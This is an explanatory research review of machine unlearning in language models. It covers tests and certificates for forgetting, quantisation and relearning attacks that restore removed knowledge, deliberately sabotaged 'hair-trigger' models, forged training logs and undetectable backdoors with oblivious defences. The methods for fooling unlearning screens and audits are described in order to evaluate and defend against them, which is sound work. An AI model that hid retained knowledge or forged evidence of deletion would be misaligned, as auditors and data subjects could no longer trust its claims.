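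Passing the screen is weak evidence of success, because it means only that the test did not detect retained knowledge. Training isn't exactly repeatable, so Yang and Yeung retrained the reference several times to see how close a candidate could reasonably come to it. In a typical model family, 90 per cent of the differences between runs on a single fact were below 0.93 nats. Only 28 per cent of the 322 candidates that passed the screen were demonstrably within this distance of the never-learned level.

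### Pass marks that the reference failed

The original plan was to certify a candidate if it passed the screen and met two fixed limits. The first was a loss of at most 0.5 nats on the facts to be kept. The second applied to a round trip, in which the tester reteaches the candidate the forgotten facts and checks that it is then within 0.5 nats of the injected model on kept facts and ordinary text. Only 3 of the 820 candidates passed everything, which appears to be a very poor result for unlearning methods.

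But when Yang and Yeung ran the retrained reference through the same checks, it failed in 44 of 45 cases. The limits were unrealistic, since even the injected model, which had learned the kept facts and never been edited, met the first limit in only 4 cases. Its median loss on those facts was 1.20 nats. The injected model also failed its own round trip in 31 cases, largely because the extra training changed any model it was applied to.

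Anyone who proposes a test of unlearning should therefore first run it on a model that ought to pass and on one that ought to fail. The screen did well by this standard. On phrasings that Yang and Yeung had set aside and used only once, it rejected the injected model in all 45 cases and accepted the reference model in 44.

Yang and Yeung also tried to fool the screen. One fake was the injected model with 10 subtracted from the logits of the forgotten answers, which divides their odds by about 22,000 but leaves the knowledge in the weights. The screen accepted this fake in 28 cases because it rejects only losses that are too low. A second check, that the typical loss on forgotten facts is close to the reference's, caught most of these. But in 12 of the 45 cases, the fake passed every test that runs the model without training it, because the penalty happened to raise the loss to about the right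 level. Yang and Yeung used the same penalty throughout, so someone who tuned it for each model could presumably fool the tests more often.

Another fake sent every question about a forgotten subject to the base model and all others to the injected model. The injected model had drifted slightly on the control facts during its extra training, but the base model by definition had not drifted on the forgotten ones. The screen rejected the fake in 35 cases because these two sets of differences didn't match.

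### When the right answer is "uncertified"

Yang and Yeung then replaced the fixed limits with ones based on the models' actual performance and the variation between retraining runs. The new certificate accepted 38 candidates in 15 of the 45 cases and returned "uncertified" in the other 30. Of the 38, 29 came from the Qwen family, whose retraining runs varied most and whose limits were therefore loosest. Only 4 candidates passed when the strictest family's tolerance was applied to every family. The certificate also compares each candidate with a retrained reference model, so it doesn't help a developer who can't afford to retrain.

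A tester without the reference model sometimes can't know what loss should count as a pass. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Suppose a model should forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, but its remaining training data includes the facts that her husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. A model retrained without the first fact might still infer it, perhaps with a loss of 1 nat. If the remaining data contained nothing relevant, the loss might be 8 nats, as for a control fact.

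Suppose two candidates have losses of 1 nat and 8 nats on this fact. If the fact can be inferred, the first candidate matches the reference, and otherwise the second does. A tester who sees only the candidates' scores and the control facts may see the same numbers whether or not the fact can be inferred. Any fixed rule would then choose the same candidate in both cases and be wrong in one of them.

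Yang and Yeung's identifiability theorem generalizes this. It assumes that different pass marks require different candidates, and that the round trip picks out a good candidate among those with enough forgetting. Under these assumptions, some rule always chooses correctly without the reference if and only if the scores the tester can see determine the reference's loss.

The problem arises in practice on TOFU, a widely used benchmark of questions about fictitious authors. The retrained reference has a loss of only about 0.5 to 2 nats on the forgotten questions, compared with about 8 on new control questions, because the style of the other answers makes the forgotten ones much easier to predict. The screen excluded all 16 candidates in each of three runs, and no realistic amount of forgetting would have satisfied it. A tester can check for this problem in advance by giving the base model the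 relevant kept facts in the prompt and measuring how well it infers the forgotten one. In a controlled experiment, an estimate based on this method had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true gap between the reference and the injected model.

A certification tool should therefore be able to return "uncertified". A tool that always picked the best candidate would have picked one for TOFU too, and its user could not have known that the pass mark was meaningless.

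The retrained reference may also be the wrong standard for facts that others imply. Wu and colleagues require that nobody be able to deduce the forgotten fact from what the model still knows, and the reference may fail this requirement. Someone who wants a family relationship removed might reasonably prefer the stricter standard, but it is harder to meet without losing other knowledge. The four methods Wu and colleagues tested either left enough facts to deduce the target or lost more than 20 per cent of the irrelevant facts while removing a single target.

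### Facts that return when the weights are rounded

The discussion so far has assumed that nobody changes the edited model after its developer releases it. People who download a model often change it, sometimes just to make it fit on a cheaper machine. They usually make it fit by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that rounding a model's weights to lower precision can undo unlearning. For methods that also tried to preserve the model's usefulness, edited models retained on average 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and 83 per cent after their weights were rounded to 4 bits.

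Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200. Four-bit rounding then uses steps of 25, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes 0. If unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 5, both versions become 0 and the edit disappears. With 8 bits the steps are about 1.56, so 3 becomes 3.1 and 5 becomes 4.7, and the edit survives. A move of 2 can still survive 4-bit rounding if the weight starts close to a rounding boundary, but with boundaries 25 apart this happens only about 8 per cent of the time. Unlearning methods usually move weights very little, to avoid damaging the model. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same explanation.

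The retrained reference shows that rounding doesn't itself create the knowledge. In the next table, the forgotten material is the Harry Potter novels and the kept material is a fan encyclopedia. The recall scores measure how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the original.

| Model | Recall of the novels, full precision | Recall of the novels, 4 bits | Knowledge of kept material, full precision |
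|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 | 66.9 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent with a constraint | 13.0 | 75.6 | 33.7 |
| NPO with a constraint | 12.4 | 70.9 | 35.1 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Gradient ascent trains the model to assign lower probability to the text it should forget, and NPO (negative preference optimization) is a gentler variant. Each can be combined with a constraint meant to keep the model's predictions on other text close to what they were. At full precision, models trained with either constrained method recall about as little of the novels as the reference model, though they score less than half as well on the kept material. Gradient ascent without the constraint passes the rounding test only because it destroyed the model, so here too, a claim that text was removed needs a claim that the model's other knowledge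 was preserved.

Rounding undoes less of the unlearning with some newer methods. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a recall of 0.87 on the novels after rounding to 4 bits, slightly lower than before rounding. On a set of news articles, recall rose by 4.69 points to 5.79, and the score for answering questions about the articles rose by 9.43 points to 28.80. The question-answering score is still below the 33.1 that Zhang and colleagues measured for their retrained reference.

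Knowledge can remain in a model after unlearning even if quantisation doesn't recover it. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), gradient ascent reduced a 6-billion-parameter model's accuracy on forgotten material from 78.9 per cent to zero. Neither 4-bit quantisation nor several kinds of prompt attack recovered the knowledge, but further training brought accuracy back to 78.2 per cent.

### Facts that return after more training

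If an attacker trains an unlearned model on the forgotten facts and the model then answers correctly, the training may have taught it the facts again. Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They collected facts that don't reveal one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and made the model unlearn all of them. Then they retrained it on 628 of them and tested it on the other 157.

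For facts learned in the model's original training, retraining the unlearned model brought its accuracy on the 157 test facts back to at least 88 per cent of what the original model reached after the same retraining. This held for every unlearning method tested, at settings that kept the model useful. The figure somewhat overstates the recovery because the questions were multiple-choice. If there are four options and the original model scores 60 per cent, a model that knows nothing would still reach 42 per cent of the original's score by guessing. A ratio of 88 per cent would mean that about 79 per cent of the original's advantage over guessing had returned.

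*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) found that harmless public text could also bring forgotten material back. In one case, a model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel reproduced it after training on general descriptions of the characters. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), Yoon, Hong and colleagues investigated what makes such text effective. They made a model forget ten of TOFU's fictitious authors, then asked it for their full names, giving only details such as place and date of birth. Training on other questions about the same authors restored few of the names, even though those questions contained them. Training on questions that asked for different authors' full names in the same sentence form restored many more.

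The second set of questions didn't contain the forgotten names, so the model can't have learned them there. The names must still have been in the weights, and unlearning had apparently suppressed a form of answer. Yoon and colleagues found that rewording the forgotten questions in many ways before unlearning made the names harder to restore.

Recent methods still have this problem. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) took models that scored zero on the forgotten facts and trained them on 10 or 30 per cent of those facts, and the models recovered much of the rest. *BLADE* (2026) introduces a method with nearly perfect scores for forgetting, but reports that both it and its strongest rival do worse when someone trains the model on the forgotten material.

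Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) report more progress in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They used Deeb and Roger's test on multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks, which the original model answered with 57.6 per cent accuracy. RMU, a standard method that pushes the activations for unwanted material towards a random vector, reduced this to 28.7 per cent, but retraining on other questions brought it back to 54.6 per cent. With the best new combination of techniques, accuracy was 25.9 per cent after unlearning and rose to only 31.6 per cent after retraining, with almost no loss on a test of general knowledge.

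Their explanation is that most unlearning changes the activations along the few directions in which they vary most. Further training easily reverses changes in these directions because so many examples share them. In a simplified model of training, the share of a change that retraining undoes is about

1 − e^(−cσ²T),

where σ² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. When retraining has undone 90 per cent of a change along one direction, it has undone only about 2.3 per cent along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. The new techniques therefore concentrate the edit on low-variance directions. Xiao and colleagues tested their own method with a limited amount of retraining, so the result doesn't show that a determined attacker would fail.

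RMU also shows how a narrow test can miss collateral damage. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) applied RMU to an 8-billion-parameter model in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* and measured its perplexity, where higher is worse. Perplexity didn't change on ordinary text, but it rose by a factor of about 100 on related biology and computer-security material that the model should have kept.

Relearning tests are easier to interpret with a retrained reference as a control. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues reduced image classifiers' accuracy on forgotten images to about 50 per cent. Training on the kept images alone brought it back to nearly 100 per cent, but did not have this effect on a retrained model. *UNO* (2025) trained unlearned image generators and their references on the forgotten material for 50 steps each. Every unlearned model recovered less than the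 reference on handwritten digits, but more on celebrity photographs. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) used the same control in a test on TOFU and found that models unlearned with its method relearned the facts more slowly than those unlearned with older methods, but faster than the reference.

### Models that agree until the next update

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that questioning a model can't, in general, reveal whether it will relearn. Their result applies even to a tester who could check every input, whereas Uddin and colleagues' theorem about finite tests relied on inputs that the tester had missed.

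The proof uses the fact that different weights can compute the same function. Take a network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. With both weights equal to 1, it returns its input unchanged. With w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, it does the same, so no question can tell the two networks apart. Now train each for one step on the example "input 1, output 2", using squared error and a step size of 0.1. The gradient for each weight depends on the size of the other:

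| Network | Weights before | Output for input 1 | Weights after | Output for input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.1 and 1.1 | 1.21 |
| Second | 10 and 0.1 | 1 | 10.01 and 1.1 | 11.01 |

The general proof considers a network whose last part computes W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹, for any invertible matrix A, leaves every output the same because A⁻¹ and A cancel, but it changes the effect of the next training step. Bakman and colleagues show that, with at least two hidden units, A can be chosen so that a single step on a given set of harmless data produces any desired output for a given input. This requires only mild conditions, such as that the model makes some error on the harmless data and that the data is not orthogonal to the chosen input. A second theorem shows that wider networks can hide more such outputs.

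They also built language models with this weakness, using a different method. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model not to give TOFU's forgotten answers at its current weights, but to give them after one training step on 32 ordinary instructions. Its score on the forgotten questions rose from 0 to 1 after the step, while the unmodified model stayed at 0. A step on a different set of general instructions also brought out the answers, but a step on mathematics problems left the score at 0.

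These models were sabotaged on purpose. Bakman and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training commonly produces anything so extreme. Whether it ever does is an open question, but they think milder forms may occur naturally.

An earlier experiment found this milder form without sabotage. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small language model on English and Korean and a reference model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the reference's outputs on both languages until their outputs almost agreed. When they trained both models on Korean again, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the reference, so its weights still contained something helpful for learning Korean that its outputs had not revealed.

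A third model, which started from random weights and learned only by imitating the reference, was about as slow to learn Korean as the reference. This suggests a remedy called distillation, in which a developer first makes a model unlearn a skill in the usual way and then trains a fresh network to imitate it. Lee and colleagues reduced the computation needed by starting from a partly randomised copy of the unlearned model. At its strongest setting, the method produced a model as resistant to relearning as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80 per cent of the computation.

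The two imitators gave nearly the same answers, so questioning them would not have shown which one would relearn Korean quickly. A record of how each was trained would have been more useful.

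## Guarantees that come from the procedure and not from the edited model

A hospital that deletes a patient's record may also have to remove the record's influence from a model it has trained. Because no one can tell from the finished weights whether it has done so, researchers have proved guarantees about the procedures that produce such models.

### A limit on what any test can detect

Training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so the same procedure can produce many different models. Let P(S) be the probability that training followed by unlearning produces a model in some set S, such as the models that a certain test flags. Let Q(S) be the same probability for a reference procedure that never used the deleted data. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, call a procedure (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every dataset, every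 choice of deleted data and every S,

P(S) ≤ e^ε Q(S) + δ and Q(S) ≤ e^ε P(S) + δ.

Retraining from scratch achieves ε = δ = 0. Koloskova and colleagues aim for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. With δ this small, a test can flag unlearned models at most about e^ε times as often as reference models. At ε = 1 that factor is about 2.72, so a test that flags 5 per cent of the reference models can flag at most 13.6 per cent of the unlearned ones. Someone given a single model, equally likely to come from either procedure, can identify its source correctly at most about 73 per cent of the time. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, and the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

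The reference procedure here is to retrain without the data and then apply the same unlearning steps. The guarantee doesn't ensure accuracy, because those steps may damage both models equally. For example, replacing all the weights with random numbers would satisfy the definition perfectly.

*An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) defines an unlearning algorithm as an update mechanism paired with a certificate. For plain retraining, the certificate is trivial: retraining is exact. This kind of certificate is a theorem about an algorithm, and a user can't check from the weights that a company ran that algorithm.

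In 2020 Chuan Guo and colleagues gave such guarantees for linear models with convex losses. In these models, a formula can estimate how far a deletion would move the best weights, and random noise hides the remaining error. Another approach reduces the computation needed for exact retraining by splitting the data into shards, training a separate network on each and combining their answers. With 20 shards, deleting one record means retraining one network on a twentieth of the data. But deleting 20 random records would mean retraining about 13 of the 20 networks. Each network also learns from less data than a single large one would.

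### Noisy fine-tuning

Koloskova and colleagues extended certified unlearning to neural networks without assuming anything about the loss or the original training. Earlier methods for non-convex losses required the loss to be smooth, which excludes networks with ReLU units.

One version of their method first clips the trained model's weights, which means scaling the whole vector down to length C₀ if it is longer. It then repeats the step

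new weights = old weights − γ × (clipped gradient) + noise.

The gradient comes only from the data to be kept and has length at most C₁ after clipping. The step size is γ, and each weight receives independent random noise with variance σ².

Imagine two runs, one starting from the original model and the other from a model trained without the deleted data. After the first clipping, they are at most 2C₀ apart. Each step can add at most 2γC₁ to this distance, however complicated the network is, and the noise gradually hides the difference. Over T steps, a sufficient variance is

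σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T).

Using more steps spreads the noise out but also gives the gradients more time to push the runs apart, so the best number of steps is T = C₀/(γC₁). With C₀ = 20, C₁ = 10 and γ = 0.01, this is 200 steps with a variance of about 830, compared with about 37,600 if all the noise is added at once. Even 830 is very large for weights whose total length is at most 20. The experiments used tighter calculations, and some runs also shrank the weights at every step.

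In one run, accuracy fell almost to zero during 30 noisy steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on the kept data then overtook retraining from scratch after about one epoch (one pass through the data). The next table gives the number of epochs needed to reach three accuracy levels on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, after deleting a random tenth of the data. The network had 20,000 weights. Model clipping, a second version of the method, clips the weights instead of the gradient at every step.

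| Target accuracy (%) | Retraining | Noise added once | Gradient clipping | Model clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 40 | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

Koloskova and colleagues attribute the savings to useful information that survives from the original model, but their theorem limits how much can survive. The proof depends only on the clipped lengths of the two starting models, so it also applies when one of them is untrained. If the procedure almost always reaches 50 per cent accuracy within 23 epochs from the original model, it must do so at least 37 per cent of the time from random weights. Running it from random weights would show how much of the savings depends on the original model.

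The method will be hard to scale up because the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. At the same σ, the vector would be about 79 times as long in GPT-2 Small as in this network. One workaround is to start from a network trained on public data and unlearn only in a few layers added on top. The public part was not trained on the deleted records, so the guarantee covers the whole model. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, this reached 60 per cent accuracy in 32 epochs, compared with 34 for retraining the added layers.

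### Audits that rerun the algorithm

An experiment can refute a claimed value of ε. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) start with several batches of data and choose half of them at random. They train a model on only the chosen batches and the permanent data, then apply the unlearning algorithm to the chosen batches. An auditor who knows the initial weights and the order of the data then uses the unlearned model to guess which batches it was trained on.

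With six batches, there are 20 ways to choose three. If δ = 0, the chance of naming the right three is at most

e^(2ε)/(e^(2ε) + 19).

The exponent is 2ε because each possible model is within ε of the reference, so two of them can differ by up to 2ε. An auditor who was right 80 per cent of the time would show that ε is at least about 2.2, ignoring sampling error. More batches allow much larger lower bounds.

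| Method | Lower bound on ε, CIFAR-100 | Lower bound on ε, Shakespeare text |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian-based update | 142.5 | 4.18 |
| Fine-tuning on the kept data | 81.5 | 16.06 |
| Gradient ascent on the deleted data | 79.5 | 0.17 |
| Model clipping, certified | about 0 | not tested |

The proof for the Hessian-based update holds only for convex losses, and this network's loss isn't convex. The update had the highest bound on CIFAR-100, even compared with methods that claim no guarantee. Its bound fell to 10 when the deleted and kept photographs came from largely different classes, so the bound also depends on which data someone asks to delete.

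A low audit bound is much weaker evidence than a high one. The audit's lower bound for model clipping was about zero even at settings that guaranteed only ε = 100,000, so the theorem's guarantee may be very loose or the audit may be weak. In a simple convex problem, where one would expect the audit to be more accurate, the best lower bound for a certified ε of 10 was 2.5. The bounds also formally apply only to claims with δ = 0.

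The audits of the uncertified methods used 50 rounds of training and unlearning for calibration and 10 for testing. These audits test an algorithm on models that the auditor made, so they can't show that a company ran the algorithm on its own model.

### Why the weights cannot prove deletion

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that no evidence about a model's final weights could establish that it has unlearned a record. They dispute the view that a model has unlearned a record if training without that record could have produced its weights.

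Each step in training a neural network uses a small batch of examples and depends only on their average gradient, so two different batches can cause the same change. Suppose a model has one weight w, which it outputs as its prediction, and its loss on a number x is ½(w − x)². Starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.1, the batch (2, 6), where the 6 is Alice's record, moves w to 0.4. The batch (3, 5) has the same average and also moves w to 0.4, so the final weight is the same with or without her data.

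A model trained on Alice's record can therefore satisfy this definition of unlearning without being changed. Its owner could truthfully say that training without her record could have produced the same weights.

A training log doesn't prove that a model was trained without Alice's record. The owner can keep every saved version of the weights and, in the log, replace each batch that contained her record with another that causes nearly the same change. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. The forged log describes a training run that could have happened but didn't. They conclude that a claim to have removed a record has to be about the algorithm the owner ran, and that outsiders must be able to examine that algorithm.

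The researchers tested forging on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For each training step that had used a particular image, they drew random batches without it and kept the one that came closest to reproducing the step. With batches of 1,000 images, the distance between the resulting weights and the recorded ones was about one millionth. Larger batches made forging easier because their averages vary less.

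Later work disputes how practical data forging is. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) finds that existing attacks leave errors that are often several orders of magnitude larger than those from honestly repeating a computation, so an auditor could detect the attacks. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves, under an assumption about the data, that a randomly drawn record is extremely unlikely to work as a forgery, but it describes deliberately constructed forgeries as a serious threat. These results make logs more useful as evidence, but they don't affect the argument about weights. That argument needs only one case where two datasets give the same result, and two identical records provide one.

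The argument also doesn't undermine (ε, δ) unlearning. That definition compares the probabilities of all possible outcomes and must hold for every dataset, so an algorithm that always leaves the model unchanged generally fails it. Thudi and colleagues accept that certified methods give rigorous guarantees, but point out that someone still has to verify that the model's owner used one.

*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) agrees that comparisons with a retrained model generally cannot be audited, and proposes testing the model's outputs for statistical independence instead. This test can expose a failure, but as with erased activations, no finite sample can confirm independence in general.

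### What an auditor could check

The simplest evidence is a log of saved weights, batches and settings. An auditor loads one saved version, repeats the recorded steps and compares the result with the next version, allowing for small differences between machines. Repeating the whole log takes about as much computation as the original training. Checking a random sample takes less and will probably expose a log with many false steps, but the auditor can't detect a well-forged step by repeating it, even many times.

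Cryptography can shift most of the work to the model's owner, much as proof-carrying code shifts it to the code's producer. The owner publishes a short fingerprint that fixes the dataset without revealing it, then supplies a proof that a stated training program, run on exactly that dataset, produced the new model. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the auditor learns nothing else about the data or the weights. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies such proofs to unlearning.

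A proof of computation doesn't by itself prevent forging, since a forged step is a correct computation on substitute data. *zkUnlearner* therefore adds defences against two known attacks, one that searches through random batches and one that replaces a record with its nearest neighbour in the same class. In principle, an auditor could block the random search by requiring the order of the data to come from a random seed that the owner can't choose. The auditor must also know where the data came from, because a dataset that officially excludes Alice's record may contain a copy under another name.

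For noisy fine-tuning, the noise needs checking too. An owner who could choose the noise might pick values that barely change the model, and an owner who saved it could later subtract it and undo much of the procedure.

Generating one of these proofs takes far more computation than the training it covers. Thudi and colleagues expect that verifying training would take too much computation for most users, and suggest that a regulator could do it instead.

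### Copies of the old model

Even a perfect proof of retraining doesn't show whether the company kept the old model. Suppose an auditor had a test for whether the company had deleted its only copy. A dishonest company could copy the file to another disk, disconnect the disk and then do exactly what an honest company would do. The auditor would see the same evidence in both cases and would have to accept both or reject both. *Proofs of No Intrusion* (Goyal and Raizes, 2025) says of stolen data that "a perfect copy leaves no evidence."

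Quantum information is different because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state perfectly. In certified deletion, the holder of a quantum ciphertext (an encrypted message) makes a measurement that destroys the information needed to read it. The result is a certificate that the message is unrecoverable, even if the decryption key later leaks. Goyal and Raizes design a test that leaves the ciphertext usable, so a quantum server can repeatedly convince a client with an ordinary computer that nobody has stolen a readable copy. Their security proof relies on assumptions about encryption.

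This wouldn't help with a model that has already run on ordinary hardware, because its owner could have copied the weights at any time. The data has to be in quantum form from the start, and the guarantee doesn't cover a message that someone has already decrypted and written down.

### Destroying a key

Stored records are easier to erase than what a model has learned from them. If a company encrypts each record with its own key, destroying the key makes every copy of the encrypted record unreadable, including backups that the company can't find. The company therefore has to control only a short key, although it still can't prove to outsiders that nobody copied the key before it was destroyed.

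*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) extends this to assistants that write notes about their users. If Alice mentions her new door code, the assistant may repeat it in a summary of the day and later in a profile. Deleting her message, or its encryption key, leaves those notes readable. The paper's system, Linera, therefore computes the key for each note from the keys of everything the language model was given while writing it. Destroying the key to Alice's message makes all the notes derived from it unreadable, and the system doesn't have to identify which notes mention the code.

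Ameur and colleagues tested this with an attacker who obtained all the stored files and the current keys. After ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered 70 of 71 forgotten secrets. The attacker recovered 67 when each item had a separate key, and none with Linera.

However, Linera also erases notes that had nothing to do with the secret. If a note depends on f messages and users delete a random fraction p of all messages, the note survives with probability close to (1 − p)^f. Deleting 1 per cent of the messages erased 73 per cent of the notes when the model wrote them from whole conversation sessions, but only 3.8 per cent when it saw four messages at a time.

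The guarantee does not cover the language model's own weights or copies of secrets that left the system earlier. Training mixes the influence of many records into the same weights, so a trained network has no separate key for each record.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that lets an attacker control a model's answers on chosen inputs. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that an attacker can plant backdoors in some models that no practical test can detect without also breaking standard cryptography. For such models, an inspection that finds nothing is not evidence that there is no backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a user can sometimes prevent a backdoor from affecting the answers without knowing whether it exists.

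These guarantees build on self-correction, a technique from the 1980s for programs that are right on most inputs. Suppose the correct function f is linear, so that f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), and that the inputs are whole numbers modulo 101, which wrap round to 0 after 100. To find f(x), the user picks a random r, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first.

Let f(x) = 3x, and suppose a backdoor makes the model answer 99 instead of 60 for x = 20. If r is 50, the user asks about 70 and 50. The correct answers are 210 and 150, which are 8 and 49 modulo 101. Subtracting gives −41, which is 60 modulo 101. The user gets the right answer without asking the model about 20.

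Suppose an attacker has corrupted 10 per cent of the model's answers. Both r and x + r are equally likely to be any number, whatever x is, so each query has a 10 per cent chance of getting a corrupted answer, and the chance that at least one of the two does is at most 20 per cent. If the user repeats the calculation 101 times with a new random r each time and takes the majority answer, that answer is wrong less than once in 100 million cases. This holds even if the attacker chooses which answers to corrupt and which x to ask about, as long as they can't predict r.

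This procedure requires no access to the weights. The user only has to know that the model is right on most random inputs, which they can establish with a modest number of labelled examples. The backdoor remains in the model, so the protection holds only if the user asks every question through the procedure.

The simple version fails when inputs are real numbers within a bounded region. Then x + r may fall outside the region, and its distribution depends on x, so an attacker can corrupt the model at the points where x + r is likely to land. Goldwasser and colleagues instead choose two points on a line through x, each uniformly distributed over the region on its own. They extend the line through the model's two answers to estimate f(x), repeat this with other pairs and take the median.

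Extending the line magnifies small errors. For inputs with n coordinates, the basic method keeps the final error below a chosen limit if the model's error on most inputs is at most 1/(20n) of that limit. With 100 coordinates, that is 1/2,000 of the limit. A similar method works for polynomials of degree d, using d + 1 points on each line, but the required accuracy increases rapidly with d.

For functions of many yes-or-no inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues can sometimes build an entire clean model. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends on whether an even or odd number of certain inputs are "yes". The method applies if the correct function is close to one in which every nonzero weight is large, as in a shallow decision tree. It queries the suspect model to find which parities matter, then estimates their weights from trusted examples. If the suspect model is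 accurate enough, a backdoor can't change which parities the method finds, so the new model is essentially the same with or without a backdoor in the suspect model.

All these results assume that the inputs follow a known distribution, usually a uniform one, and that the correct answers are close to a function of the right kind. The guarantee fails if these assumptions about the task, which the attacker doesn't control, are false. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that if the correct function has no structure, querying a suspect model saves essentially nothing compared with training a new one. It is not known whether tasks such as recognising photographs have enough structure for the method to work.
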